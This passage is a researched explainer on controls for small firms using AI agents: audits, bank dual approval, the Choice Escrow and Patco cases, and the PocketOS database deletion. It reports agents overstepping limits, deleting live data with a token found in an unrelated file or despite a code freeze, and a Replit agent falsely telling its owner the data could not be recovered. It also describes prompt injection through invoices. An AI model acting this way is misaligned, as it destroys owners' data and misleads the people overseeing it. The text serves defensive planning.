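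In villages where an audit was not guaranteed, 27.7% of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where it was. That reduction of almost a third was worth about $750 on a typical project. The estimate is imprecise. On a broader measure that includes culverts and retaining walls, the reduction was 9.1 percentage points, with a margin of error from under 1 point to over 17.

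The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce theft. Engineers finished measuring the roads before the final round of audits began, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did not do significantly better than villages still waiting for their first visit. The auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so a dishonest official risked public shame more than prison. Where the village head faced reelection within two years, the missing share fell to about 6%.

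Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly paperwork problems, such as missing receipts, that do not prove theft. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not examine.

Olken also tried to get more villagers to monitor the spending. Anonymous comment forms reduced the missing money only where schools handed them out, bypassing the village government. Crundwell's control of the mail weakened oversight in the same way as an official's control of the forms. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reexamined the experiment and found that villagers' involvement reduced missing money only where no audit was coming. An owner who hires an outside accountant might likewise stop reading the bank statement.

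Random assignment makes it very likely that the audits caused the drop. A small office can use the same method by telling the bookkeeper in advance that an outsider will certainly check the books, and by letting other people hear the result. It should not expect the same percentage drop, because a false invoice for office supplies leaves much less to examine a year later than a road that an engineer can dig up.

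### Theft reports in 392 restaurants

The restaurants resemble a small office more closely, with about 15 servers working in each in a given week. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied software that sent managers a weekly report of suspected theft by each server. In the most common scheme, a customer pays for a drink, and the server then uses the restaurant's computer to move the drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. The second customer's payment covers the recorded sale, and the server keeps the first customer's money. The software looked for blatant cases of this and for suspicious refunds and canceled sales.

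The restaurants belonged to five chains. Each restaurant got the software when the vendor's installation team reached it, apparently regardless of how much its staff stole, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had just received it with others still waiting. If flagged theft fell by $25 a week in the first group and by $1 a week in the second, they would attribute a $24 weekly reduction to the software. The vendor also ran the software on older sales records, which gave the researchers a measure of earlier thefts that managers had never seen.

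Flagged theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22% of the average amount flagged. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, so it was not just a brief reaction to something new. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7%, which is more than a hundred times the fall in flagged theft. The software may have flagged only a small fraction of the real theft, or servers who could no longer steal safely may have worked harder for tips. The researchers think harder work is the likelier explanation, but they could not rule out that managers had more time to improve the service.

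Firing thieves explains little of the change. The same servers stole less after the software arrived, and even once managers could see thefts, a recent theft did not make a server more likely to leave. Managers were reluctant to dismiss trained staff, and most seem to have announced the new software or hinted at it. The software did not block any transfers on the computer, so servers could still have stolen in the same way.

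This is weaker evidence of cause than Olken's, because it depends on the vendor's account of the installation schedule. The restaurants also began receiving rankings of their servers' productivity at the same time, but bartenders, whom the rankings left out, had similar sales gains, which makes the rankings a less likely explanation. The researchers also could not see whether servers started stealing food or liquor instead.

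For a small office, the result supports regular reports on each person's transactions, provided that someone other than that person receives them. Even excellent monitoring software would have done little to protect Dixon if the reports had gone only to Crundwell.

### Which effects survive when the actor is an agent

A check can deter people who expect to be caught, detect wrongdoing after it happens, or prevent it by removing the opportunity. Both field experiments mainly measured deterrence, so the best causal evidence for checks concerns the effect that is most doubtful with an AI agent.

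An owner can write in the agent's instructions that an accountant will examine every payment, which may change what the agent does. But neither study gives reason to expect a reduction of a fifth or a third, because the village heads and servers had elections or jobs to lose. The warning also doesn't help when an agent has mistaken a false invoice for a real one, because the payment then appears to follow its instructions. Announcing checks is still worthwhile because it can deter the people around the agent, such as the employee who set it up.

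Servers who heard about the software changed their own behavior, but when a review finds a problem with an agent, the owner must narrow its permissions, correct its instructions or replace it. Otherwise next month's review will probably find the same error.

Independent records help detect a bad payment whatever the motive, because the bank lists it whether a thief, a confused agent or a prompt injection caused it. But the owner has to get that list directly from the bank. An agent that manages the firm's inbox is in the same position as the relative who sorted Crundwell's mail, and it may file away a bank alert as routine without intending to hide it. It is safer for the owner to log in to the bank with a password the agent doesn't have and look at everything in the firm's name, including accounts, payees and authorized users the agent has never mentioned. For a few payments each month,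 the owner should also ask whether the work or delivery actually happened, a question Dixon's auditors never put to the engineer. Asking the agent to explain a strange payment is a poor substitute, for the same reason that asking Crundwell was.

Crundwell was taking about $15,000 a month from Dixon when she started in 1991, so a mayor who received every statement directly from the bank could have stopped her after a loss of roughly that amount. A faulty agent's first losses could be larger, so an organization needs a payment cap as well as a review.

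Removing the opportunity carries over best to AI agents, because a limit at the bank works whatever the agent's motive. Since the fraud, Dixon has required several people to approve payments and sign checks. But the jobs given to relatives in Indonesia show that closing one route can push misconduct into another. An agent could do something similar without greed. If the bank blocks its payment of an overdue bill, it might try a company card whose details are in the firm's files. The owner therefore has to limit every route by which money can leave. An owner who tries to cover them all by approving every action personally may stop reading the requests if there are many.

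### Mandatory leave for an agent

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025) expects banks to keep employees in sensitive positions away from work for at least two consecutive weeks, on the grounds that most internal frauds need the offender's constant presence. It also requires a bank to cut off the absent employee's remote access, stop colleagues from carrying out that person's instructions, and have someone else process the daily work. Crundwell was away for 16 weeks in one year, but her colleagues in Dixon went on following her instructions about the mail. The Office of the Washington State Auditor similarly tells small governments to make it clear that nobody will hold work for an absent colleague.

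The nearest equivalent is to pause the agent while a person does its work. Closing the chat window is not enough. The owner should also revoke the agent's access tokens, including refresh tokens, and look for anything that still acts on its behalf, such as scheduled payments, email forwarding rules or other agents that take instructions from it. The person who takes over should work from suppliers' original messages and the bank's own records. Using the agent's notes or its list of outstanding bills would repeat the mistake of requesting only the statements on Crundwell's list.

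The Federal Reserve advises that the absence last long enough for pending transactions to clear. For a small firm, two weeks that include the end of a month would also cover the reconciliation. If 15 invoices arrive each week and each takes ten minutes, a person would spend five hours on payments and perhaps another three on the reconciliation. The guidance lets smaller institutions consider continuously rotating assignments instead. A firm could adapt this by having a person take over one of the agent's tasks each month, such as supplier payments in March and customer refunds in April.

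Pausing an agent is less likely to interrupt a fault than an employee's leave is to interrupt a fraud, because an agent that paid a false supplier in May has no deception to maintain. The pause helps because the person who takes over may notice a payee that nobody recognizes or a reminder from a supplier whose money went elsewhere.

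## Payment approval at the bank: the Choice Escrow case

By the time a person takes over an agent's work and spots a payee that nobody recognizes, the money has already left. Dual approval at the bank can stop such a payment before it goes out. A small Missouri firm turned down this control in 2009 and lost $440,000 the following year. It sued its bank, and the federal appeals court decision, *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (8th Cir. 2014), shows what a business risks when one login can send a wire.

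Choice Escrow held buyers' money until their property purchases closed, then wired it to the sellers. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered four safeguards for online wires:

- Each user had a separate ID and password.
- Software called PassMark checked whether the user's computer matched one it had recorded, and asked security questions if it did not.
- A customer could set a daily limit on wires, and the bank would automatically refuse anything above it.
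- Under "dual control," the bank's name for dual approval, a wire waited in a queue until a second user logged in and approved it.

Choice used the first two safeguards but declined the daily limit and dual control, and it signed a waiver for dual control. Two employees could each send a wire alone.

In November 2009, Jim Payne of Choice forwarded the bank a warning about thieves who used computer viruses to steal bank logins and wire money abroad. He asked whether the bank could limit foreign wires. The bank replied that it could not block only foreign wires, and again recommended dual control. Payne declined because a colleague was often alone in the office, which would make dual control tough "unless we all shared pass words."

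Such a virus later infected an employee's computer. It gave a thief her password and let him imitate her computer, so PassMark did not detect him. On March 17, 2010, he ordered a single wire of $440,000 to Cyprus. The bank routinely faxed Choice a confirmation after each wire, but by then the money had gone. Attempts to recover it failed.

### How Article 4A assigns the loss

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt as their own, governs electronic payments between businesses and their banks. Both sides agreed that Mississippi's version applied. It assigns the loss from a fraudulent order as follows:

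1. The bank bears the loss unless it can show that one of two exceptions applies.
2. Under the first exception, the customer pays if it authorized the order or is bound by it under the law of agency, the rules on when one party's acts bind another. The court called this rare, because a bank usually cannot tell who sent an electronic order.
3. The second exception requires a security procedure, agreed between bank and customer, for verifying that orders come from the customer. The procedure must be commercially reasonable. A court considers the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.
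4. The bank must also prove that it accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instructions from the customer. Good faith means honesty and reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing.
5. If the bank proves all this, the customer bears the loss.

The customer also bears the risk if it declined a reasonable procedure the bank offered and agreed in writing to be bound by orders sent under a weaker one. Article 4A lets the customer shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief had no help from anyone the customer trusted with payments and did not use the customer's systems or information from a source it controlled. This would not have helped Choice, because the virus was on its own computer.

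The main dispute was over commercial reasonableness. Federal guidance from 2005 recommended at least two kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a recognized computer. The court accepted that this alone may have been inadequate by 2010, when viruses could imitate both. Dual control made up for the weakness, because a thief would have needed a second, independent set of credentials, and a pending wire that nobody recognized would have alerted the firm to the break-in.

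The court rejected Choice's argument that it had too few people for dual control. One employee could enter a wire in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon, and an escrow firm generally knows its closing dates in advance. Choice could also have authorized more employees. The colleague who was often alone was not an authorized user, so she could not have sent a wire with or without dual control. A five-person firm that knows when its bills are due would have trouble making the same argument.

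Choice also wanted the bank to have a person review each order for anything unusual. The thief had written "invoice:equipment" on the wire, and an escrow company buys little equipment. But BancorpSouth had about 400,000 checking customers, and the court found that Article 4A did not require the bank to know each one's business. The wire was not the largest Choice had sent, and the court contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a bank allowed $5 million in overdrafts on an account that usually held nothing. An owner should therefore not count on the bank to notice that an agent is paying for something the firm never buys.

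Payne's email about foreign wires did not help Choice either, because the court read it as a question, not an instruction. An owner who wants the bank to restrict payments needs the bank to confirm the restriction in writing. The contract also required Choice to cover the bank's legal fees, and the court allowed the bank to pursue them. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that legal experts expected the decision to discourage other victims from suing.

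### Patco and the protection for consumers

Two years earlier, a different appeals court had ruled against a bank on commercial reasonableness in a case involving Patco Construction, a customer of Ocean Bank in Maine. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves made six withdrawals from Patco's account. Midpage's case summary, *Patco Construction Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*, puts the total at $588,851, of which the bank recovered $243,407, leaving Patco short by about $345,000.

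Ocean Bank also used passwords, device recognition and security questions. In 2008, it lowered the amount that triggered the questions to $1, so customers had to answer them for almost every payment. This gave a virus that records keystrokes many more chances to capture the answers, and the thieves answered correctly. The legal site Mondaq quotes the court's finding that the bank's own system had flagged each withdrawal as unusually high-risk. The bank let the withdrawals through, and it had not adopted other common security measures, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

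In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit reversed a lower court's ruling that Ocean Bank's security procedure was reasonable. It left open whether the bank had to repay everything and sent the case back to determine what obligations Patco had under Article 4A. The decision is compatible with Choice Escrow because BancorpSouth had offered its customer a suitable, stronger control and had the customer's signed refusal, while Ocean Bank had weakened its own procedure and ignored its own warnings.

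Consumers have better protection than businesses. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally limits a consumer's loss to $50 if they report a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft. The limit rises to $500 if they report it later but within 60 days of receiving the bank statement. Business accounts have no such cap. The Act's limits do not cover transfers by someone the consumer gave the card or password to, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorized. It is less clear how this applies to a password given to software.

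### What banks told customers in autumn 2026

Axios reported in October that major US banks were finding AI agents in customer accounts, generally because customers had shared their logins (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). Most banks require a human to log in, so an agent's login breaks their guidelines even with the customer's consent. Many banks could not tell whether the customer had directed an agent's actions. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Fortune reported that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*).

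A firm that relies on a shared password could therefore find its agent locked out on the day a bill is due. Most banks already allow read-only access or are moving toward it, according to Mills. With read-only access, an agent can match payments to invoices and prepare a list of bills, but the owner has to send the money.

Banks also revised their terms on liability. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a notice of terms that took effect on November 24, warns customers that the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as the customer's own. The customer is responsible for managing the tool's access, which the bank may block. The agreement may be stricter than the notice. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes it as saying that an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification,"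 and reports that it covers business banking.

Bank of America emailed customers in October asking them not to share their usernames and passwords with AI assistants. The bank warned that customers who do so anyway are "responsible for activity resulting from that access" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). Keverenge notes that the warning does not override federal protection against unauthorized transfers, which mainly helps consumers. Citi's November terms go further. According to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, Citi treats whatever an outside agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent.

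It is uncertain how far such terms can override Article 4A, which limits how much a contract can change its rules on unauthorized payments. Choice's contract had a clause requiring the firm to cover the bank's losses and legal fees. The trial court thought the clause could make a customer hand back money that Article 4A required the bank to refund. The appeals court enforced only the part about legal fees, because the bank had not asked for anything else. If a thief took over an agent and the bank's procedure was as weak as Ocean Bank's, the new terms would put the loss on the customer, but Article 4A would put it on the bank. Neither *Choice Escrow* nor *Patco* settles which would prevail.

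### When the agent holds the login

Suppose the five-person firm gives its agent the bank password, and a thief copies the password from the agent's files and wires $40,000 to himself. This is very close to *Choice Escrow*. The owner did not authorize the wire, so the result depends on whether the bank's security procedure was reasonable and whether the bank followed it in good faith. If both are true, the firm bears the loss. Letting the agent also receive the bank's one-time login codes makes the theft easier, because a thief who controls the agent then has everything the bank checks.

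An agent can also lose money by mistake, such as by misreading a $4,800 invoice and paying $48,000. The bank would likely argue that the firm authorized the payment, since the owner gave the agent the login to pay bills. Wells Fargo already takes this position on people. Its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that took effect in May, makes a customer responsible for transactions by a delegate (someone the customer has allowed to use the account), "including those you did not want or intend," unless the law prohibits it.

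That agreement defines a delegate as a person. Agency law also developed around people, and the court in *Choice Escrow* had no reason to consider whether software can bind a business as an employee can. The bank may not need to show that it can, however, because an order that passes a reasonable security procedure can leave the loss with the firm even if the firm never authorized the amount. The owner's best hope is then the supplier, who may well return an overpayment. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that researchers argue nobody currently has to compensate a customer for this kind of mistake by an agent.

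Deception is harder to classify. If a human bookkeeper believes the false invoice from Harbor Office Supply and pays it, the firm has authorized the payment and the bank has done what the firm asked. The same reasoning probably applies to an agent that believes the invoice. But suppose the invoice contains a prompt injection that makes the agent wire $40,000 to an account the owner has never heard of. The firm could argue that the order came from the criminal, who used the agent much as the thief in *Choice Escrow* used a virus. Even if a court agreed, the firm might still bear the loss, as Choice did after a criminal sent an order in its name.

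The firm may have a better argument about the bank's procedure. It could argue that a password and a device check are no longer commercially reasonable when the bank knows that agents are logging in as customers, or that a bank does not act in good faith if it detects an agent and lets an unusual payment through. *Choice Escrow* gives some support to the first argument, since the court accepted that new threats can make an old procedure inadequate. *Patco* gives some support to both, because Ocean Bank did not act on its own warnings. However, neither case involved an AI agent, and a bank would have a strong defense if the customer had refused its offer of dual approval. Congress could also intervene. Representative Sam Liccardo wrote on October 27 that Congress must determine who is liable when agents exceed their authority, in a post reproduced in LampLighter's *Bank of America* (2026).

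An owner can't rely on a legal argument like this. Even a firm that wins has to manage without the money until the case ends, and Choice's lawsuit was still in the courts four years after the theft.

### Controls outside the agent's reach

The bank can enforce several limits that no text in an email or invoice can change, provided the agent's login cannot alter them.

| Control | What the bank does | What can still get through |
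|---|---|---|
| Dual approval | Holds a payment until a second user approves it from a separate login | A false invoice that the second user approves without checking |
| Approved payee list | Refuses transfers to accounts that are not on the list | An overpayment to a listed supplier, or a false supplier that someone has added |
| Positive pay | Compares each check with the firm's list of checks it has written, and queries any mismatch | Wires and other electronic transfers, or a false check that is on the firm's list |
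| Transfer limit | Refuses transfers above a set amount per payment or per day | Repeated payments below the limit |
| Separate account | Gives the agent's login access to one account with a small balance | Everything in that account, including later top-ups |

Dual approval would have been the best protection for Choice, but it works for an organization using an AI agent only if the agent never obtains the second login. An agent that manages the owner's inbox may be able to request a password reset and open the link. The owner should have the bank send resets, codes and alerts to a phone or email address the agent cannot reach. Payne's remark about sharing passwords describes the same failure among people, since anyone who knows both logins can create and approve a payment alone.

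A two-signature rule for checks does not provide dual approval for electronic payments. Wells Fargo's online service agreement for businesses waives any two-signature requirement for electronic transfers, so one authorized person can send money that would need two signatures if paid by check. An owner who set up a two-signature account years ago may wrongly assume the rule also applies online.

A transfer limit would have stopped the theft from Choice even without a second user. The court gave the example of a $10,000 daily limit, under which the bank would have automatically refused the $440,000 wire. But Choice sometimes wired several hundred thousand dollars, so it would have had to raise such a low limit for many closings. A limit suits a firm better if its regular bills are small and similar. Even then, a limit on wires may not apply to online bill payments or debit cards, and at least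 one AI agent running a shop has had a debit card.

An approved payee list would block the wire to Cyprus and the first payment to Harbor Office Supply. Its protection depends on how names are added, so the owner should add each new supplier personally, after calling a phone number that did not come from the invoice. The list should also fix each supplier's account number so that nobody can swap in a new one. Some banks cannot enforce the restriction a customer wants, as Choice learned when it asked about foreign wires.

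Positive pay is useful mainly to firms that still write checks. It catches checks that a thief has forged or altered, but an agent that both writes the checks and prepares the list of issued checks can write a false check and add it to the list. Someone else therefore has to prepare or approve the list. Banks offer a similar service for electronic withdrawals, in which the firm names the companies that may take money from its account and the bank blocks other withdrawals or asks the firm about them.

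A separate account protects the main account only if the agent's login cannot reach the main one. Wells Fargo's online service shows a customer's eligible accounts on one summary page, so opening a second account under the owner's login would add little protection. The owner needs a separate user with access to only the small account, or an account at another bank.

Not every small business has access to these controls. BancorpSouth offered Choice dual control and daily wire limits in 2009. Wells Fargo offers tools that restrict what a delegate can do, including view-only access, but warns that some features are not available for every account. Many banks sell dual approval and positive pay as part of cash-management services, which may require a particular business account and carry a monthly fee. The owner should ask for the full price, including any charge per user or per payment, and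 ask which types of payment each control covers.

An owner can judge the fee by comparing it with the money it protects. If a bank charges $50 a month for dual approval on an account that holds $60,000, the firm pays $600 a year, or 1% of the balance. Assuming the control reliably prevents a total loss, it pays for itself if such a loss would otherwise happen more than once in a hundred years. An owner who can't get dual approval at an acceptable price can still give the agent read-only access and send the payments personally, which might take half an hour a week for a firm with 15 weekly bills.

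## Deleted data: the PocketOS incident

A bank can hold or refuse a payment, but a firm's records are usually stored with other companies, each with its own rules about who can delete what. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for rental businesses, mainly car rental firms. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud host. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI.

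### Nine seconds on a Friday

The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, set out the sequence on X the next day:

1. An agent in Cursor, a coding tool, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a login or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database.
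3. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove the web addresses of PocketOS's services.
4. It sent Railway a single command, volumeDelete, with the token and the volume's ID. The command did not specify staging or any other environment, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live data and also Railway's scheduled backups of that data. The deletion took nine seconds.

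Crane wrote this before the recovery, when he was furious with both suppliers, but Railway later confirmed the command and the stored token.

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old, so every reservation and new sign-up since then was missing. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but its payment processor kept billing them.

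More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it that Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. PocketOS therefore spent most of the two days waiting for the restoration to begin.

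Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explained that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of customers' data in case a data center fails, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The agent's command had also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. Crane evidently did not know about the offsite copies when he restored the old backup.

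### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane published the reply as a written confession.

A language model answers this kind of question, like any other, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. The conversation contained the rules, the command and a question from an angry customer, and an admission of guilt fits all three. The model had no record of its reasons apart from any notes it wrote while working. Readers can check part of the reply against the command, which did not specify an environment, but they have no way to check the statement that the agent "guessed", so that statement is not evidence of a motive.

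An agent's account can also be wrong about plain facts. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune reported that the agent afterwards said it had panicked and told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. An owner who had believed the agent would have given up on data that still existed, so after an incident the host is a better source than the agent on whether data can be recovered.

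Replit responded with technical changes, including automatic separation of test and live databases. PocketOS already had a separate test environment, but the token let the agent act outside it.

### Five safeguards

| Safeguard | In place on April 24? | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for the agent | Yes, from both Cursor and PocketOS | Did not stop it |
| Token limited to one environment | Railway offered one, but PocketOS did not use it | Would probably have stopped it, but may not have worked for web addresses |
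| Confirmation outside the agent's reach | Not for commands sent by software | Would have stopped it if the person asked had refused |
| Delayed deletion | Only for deletions in Railway's dashboard | Would have let PocketOS reverse it |
| Independent backups | PocketOS had a three-month-old copy, and Railway had offsite copies | Reversed it after about two days |

The written rules were weaker than the agent's confession suggests. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the command the agent sent to Railway, though a sensible employee would have understood the rule's purpose. Crane says that PocketOS's own project rules also applied. A longer list of rules might have helped, but its author would have had to foresee a token in an unrelated file, and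 no software would have enforced the list.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that every token is "effectively root," meaning that it can do anything, and that a customer cannot limit one by action, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that a token with the right scope was available. An account token gives access to everything the customer has on Railway, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to as little as one environment in one project. Railway also supports OAuth for outside apps. Crane's token was an account token, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious.

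Crane was wrong that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by environment, but largely right that they can't be restricted by action. *Public API*, Railway's guide for developers, describes three types of token that customers can create in the dashboard. The types differ in where they work, but the guide doesn't describe any of them as read-only or limited to one kind of change.

It is also doubtful that the narrower token would have allowed Crane to do what he needed. In the forum thread *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, a customer, seanbnu, could not add a web address, and another member replied that project tokens cannot do this. That member was not on Railway's staff and may have been mistaken. If the answer was right, Crane's next option was a workspace token, which gives access to everything in the workspace and could have been used to delete the same database.

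Users on Railway's forum had steered at least one earlier customer toward the broad token. About two years ago, in the thread *API key with restricted scope*, a user named pascal wanted a token for a single project but kept getting errors. Two people suggested an account token instead. He eventually worked out that a project token needs a different label in the request, which Railway had not documented.

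In August 2026, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete live data. According to the accepted answer, Railway has no such token. The answer recommended giving the agent written instructions to ask before any destructive action, the safeguard that had already failed at PocketOS.

An owner can act without waiting for the host to settle this. The agent found the token, which nobody had given it, in a file it could read, and the token still worked because it was long-lived. Searching the files the agent could read for stored keys and canceling the unused ones would have removed its means of deleting the volume.

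The agent took the only route that did not require confirmation. In Railway's dashboard, a destructive change requires an administrator, who must also pass a second login check if the account has one, according to Abdelwahab in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. A command sent by software needed only a valid token. Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. An agent can easily type a name, but a text to the owner's phone would stop it. An email would work only if the agent cannot read the inbox.

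Delayed deletion had the same gap, because software commands skipped the delay. Since August 2025, when Railway announced the feature in *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025), deleting a volume in the dashboard has started a 48-hour wait. Railway marks the volume for deletion and emails the administrators, who can cancel during that time.

Railway knew about this before the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days earlier, a customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command and lost live data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Railway's instructions for the command included a warning that deletion was permanent, but an agent that never opens the instructions won't see it.

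A week after PocketOS lost its database, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions made by software would also wait 48 hours, and gave the incident as the reason. An agent appears unable to shorten this wait. When a customer wanted a volume deleted sooner in August, Railway's automated support replied that nobody, including staff, could shorten the window (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026).

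The lost data was finally restored from the offsite copies, but an owner should not count on a host to have such copies or use them. The employee who answered antjanlaban did not mention any, although according to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps them for everyone.

### Damage in seconds, review once a month

A monthly review can interrupt a billing scheme that runs for more than a year, but it is too infrequent to stop damage like that at PocketOS, which the agent did in nine seconds.

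More frequent review would not have prevented the loss. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the data was already gone. Someone watching the agent could not have intervened in time either. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another case, in which an agent allegedly deleted about 466 files a second. Reading that list at one file name per second would take a person more than 13 hours.

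For deleted data, the maximum loss depends on the age of the newest copy that the agent cannot delete:

records lost = records created per day × days since the newest copy out of the agent's reach

A rental firm that takes 40 bookings a day loses 3,600 of them if its latest recoverable backup is 90 days old, and at most 40 if it makes a recoverable backup every night. The number lost does not depend on how often the owner reviews the agent's work.

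If the host delays deletion, a review can still save the data, provided the owner looks before the delay ends. For example, if an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, so an owner who checks at 9 a.m. on Monday is 16 hours late. Railway's email to administrators could help only if someone reads it over the weekend.

Owners also need to check their data for gradual damage. Railway's guide *Backups* lists retention periods of six days for daily backups, 27 days for weekly ones and 89 days for monthly ones. If an agent has been overwriting customers' phone numbers with wrong ones for 25 days, every remaining daily backup contains errors. An owner who checks the data once a month needs to keep monthly backups too.

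### What the 48-hour delay does not cover

The delay applies when someone deletes a volume. It does nothing for a volume that still exists but has been emptied.

Shortly after Railway published its account of PocketOS, someone ran DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on the production database of another small business, a children's science education franchise in Atlantic Canada. The command deletes a whole group of tables and whatever depends on them, and the database held bookings, customers and financial records. About 20 minutes later the customer, docrocket-mad, asked on Railway's forum for any way to recover the data, in a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The thread does not establish whether a person or an AI agent ran the command.

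The customer pointed to the offsite copies that had saved PocketOS and was told that the two cases were very different. At PocketOS, the command went to Railway and removed the volume, which Railway has safeguards for. Here the command went to the database inside the volume, and Railway saw a working volume whose owner had made a valid change. Railway could not undo that change unless the customer had set up backups. When the thread closed, the customer had saved a copy of the damaged files and was trying to rebuild the data from the database's internal log. docrocket-mad accepted the explanation but said that Railway's post had arguably led customers to expect more protection than they had.

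An agent could do the same damage at any firm where it has the database's own password. It would not need a token from the host, so neither a narrower token nor the 48-hour delay would stop it. The remedy is to give the agent a database login that can read and add records but cannot delete tables.

Wiping a volume, which erases its contents but keeps the disk, is another gap. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* accidentally replacing a volume, and was told that the 48-hour grace period covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones. Railway still warns customers that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Well before the PocketOS incident, another customer, tlonny, raised this worry in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, because he often wiped test volumes and feared wiping the live one.

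On May 15, Railway released point-in-time recovery for Postgres, the database program in the science franchise's case. The feature continuously saves a log of changes, so a customer can restore the database to the minute before a bad command. The customer has to switch it on beforehand, because it cannot restore anything from before its first full copy.

### How often agents delete data

The largest collection of such cases comes from Cyera, a data-security company with a commercial interest in the subject. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, the security press and online forums. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to discard irrelevant records and sort the rest, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses,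 of which 188 involved direct harm by an AI system without an outside attacker. In July, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promoted the launch of its own product for controlling agents.

The collection includes 65 cases of deleted data or code, and Halamish and Tokarev attribute most of them to coding agents that did not have to ask for confirmation. It is hard to say what share of the total that is, because the published categories add up to 218 incidents, not 188, and they do not explain the difference. Halamish and Tokarev also describe some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, which contradicts both Crane and Railway.

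The 65 cases show that deletion is a recurring failure, but a firm could not calculate its own risk even from a complete count of public reports. Nobody knows how many agents worked all year without deleting anything, or how many owners restored a backup and told no one. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, but far more people were using coding agents by then.

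### A copy the agent cannot delete

The best precaution is cheap enough to be worth taking even if such a deletion is unlikely. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* compares three kinds of backup and explains that only a dump survives the deletion of the volume or the whole project. A dump is a file containing the entire database, which the customer makes and stores somewhere else. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte a month for storage. A firm with a 2-gigabyte dump could keep one for each of the last 30 nights for 90 cents a month, plus a charge for moving the data.

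The guide suggests storing the dumps either in a separate storage area at Railway or with another company. Using another company is safer against an agent, because an account token like Crane's gives access to everything the customer has on Railway, including any dumps stored there. The nightly program that uploads the dumps also needs a key, which an agent might find just as the PocketOS agent found the token. That key should allow adding new files but not deleting or replacing old ones.

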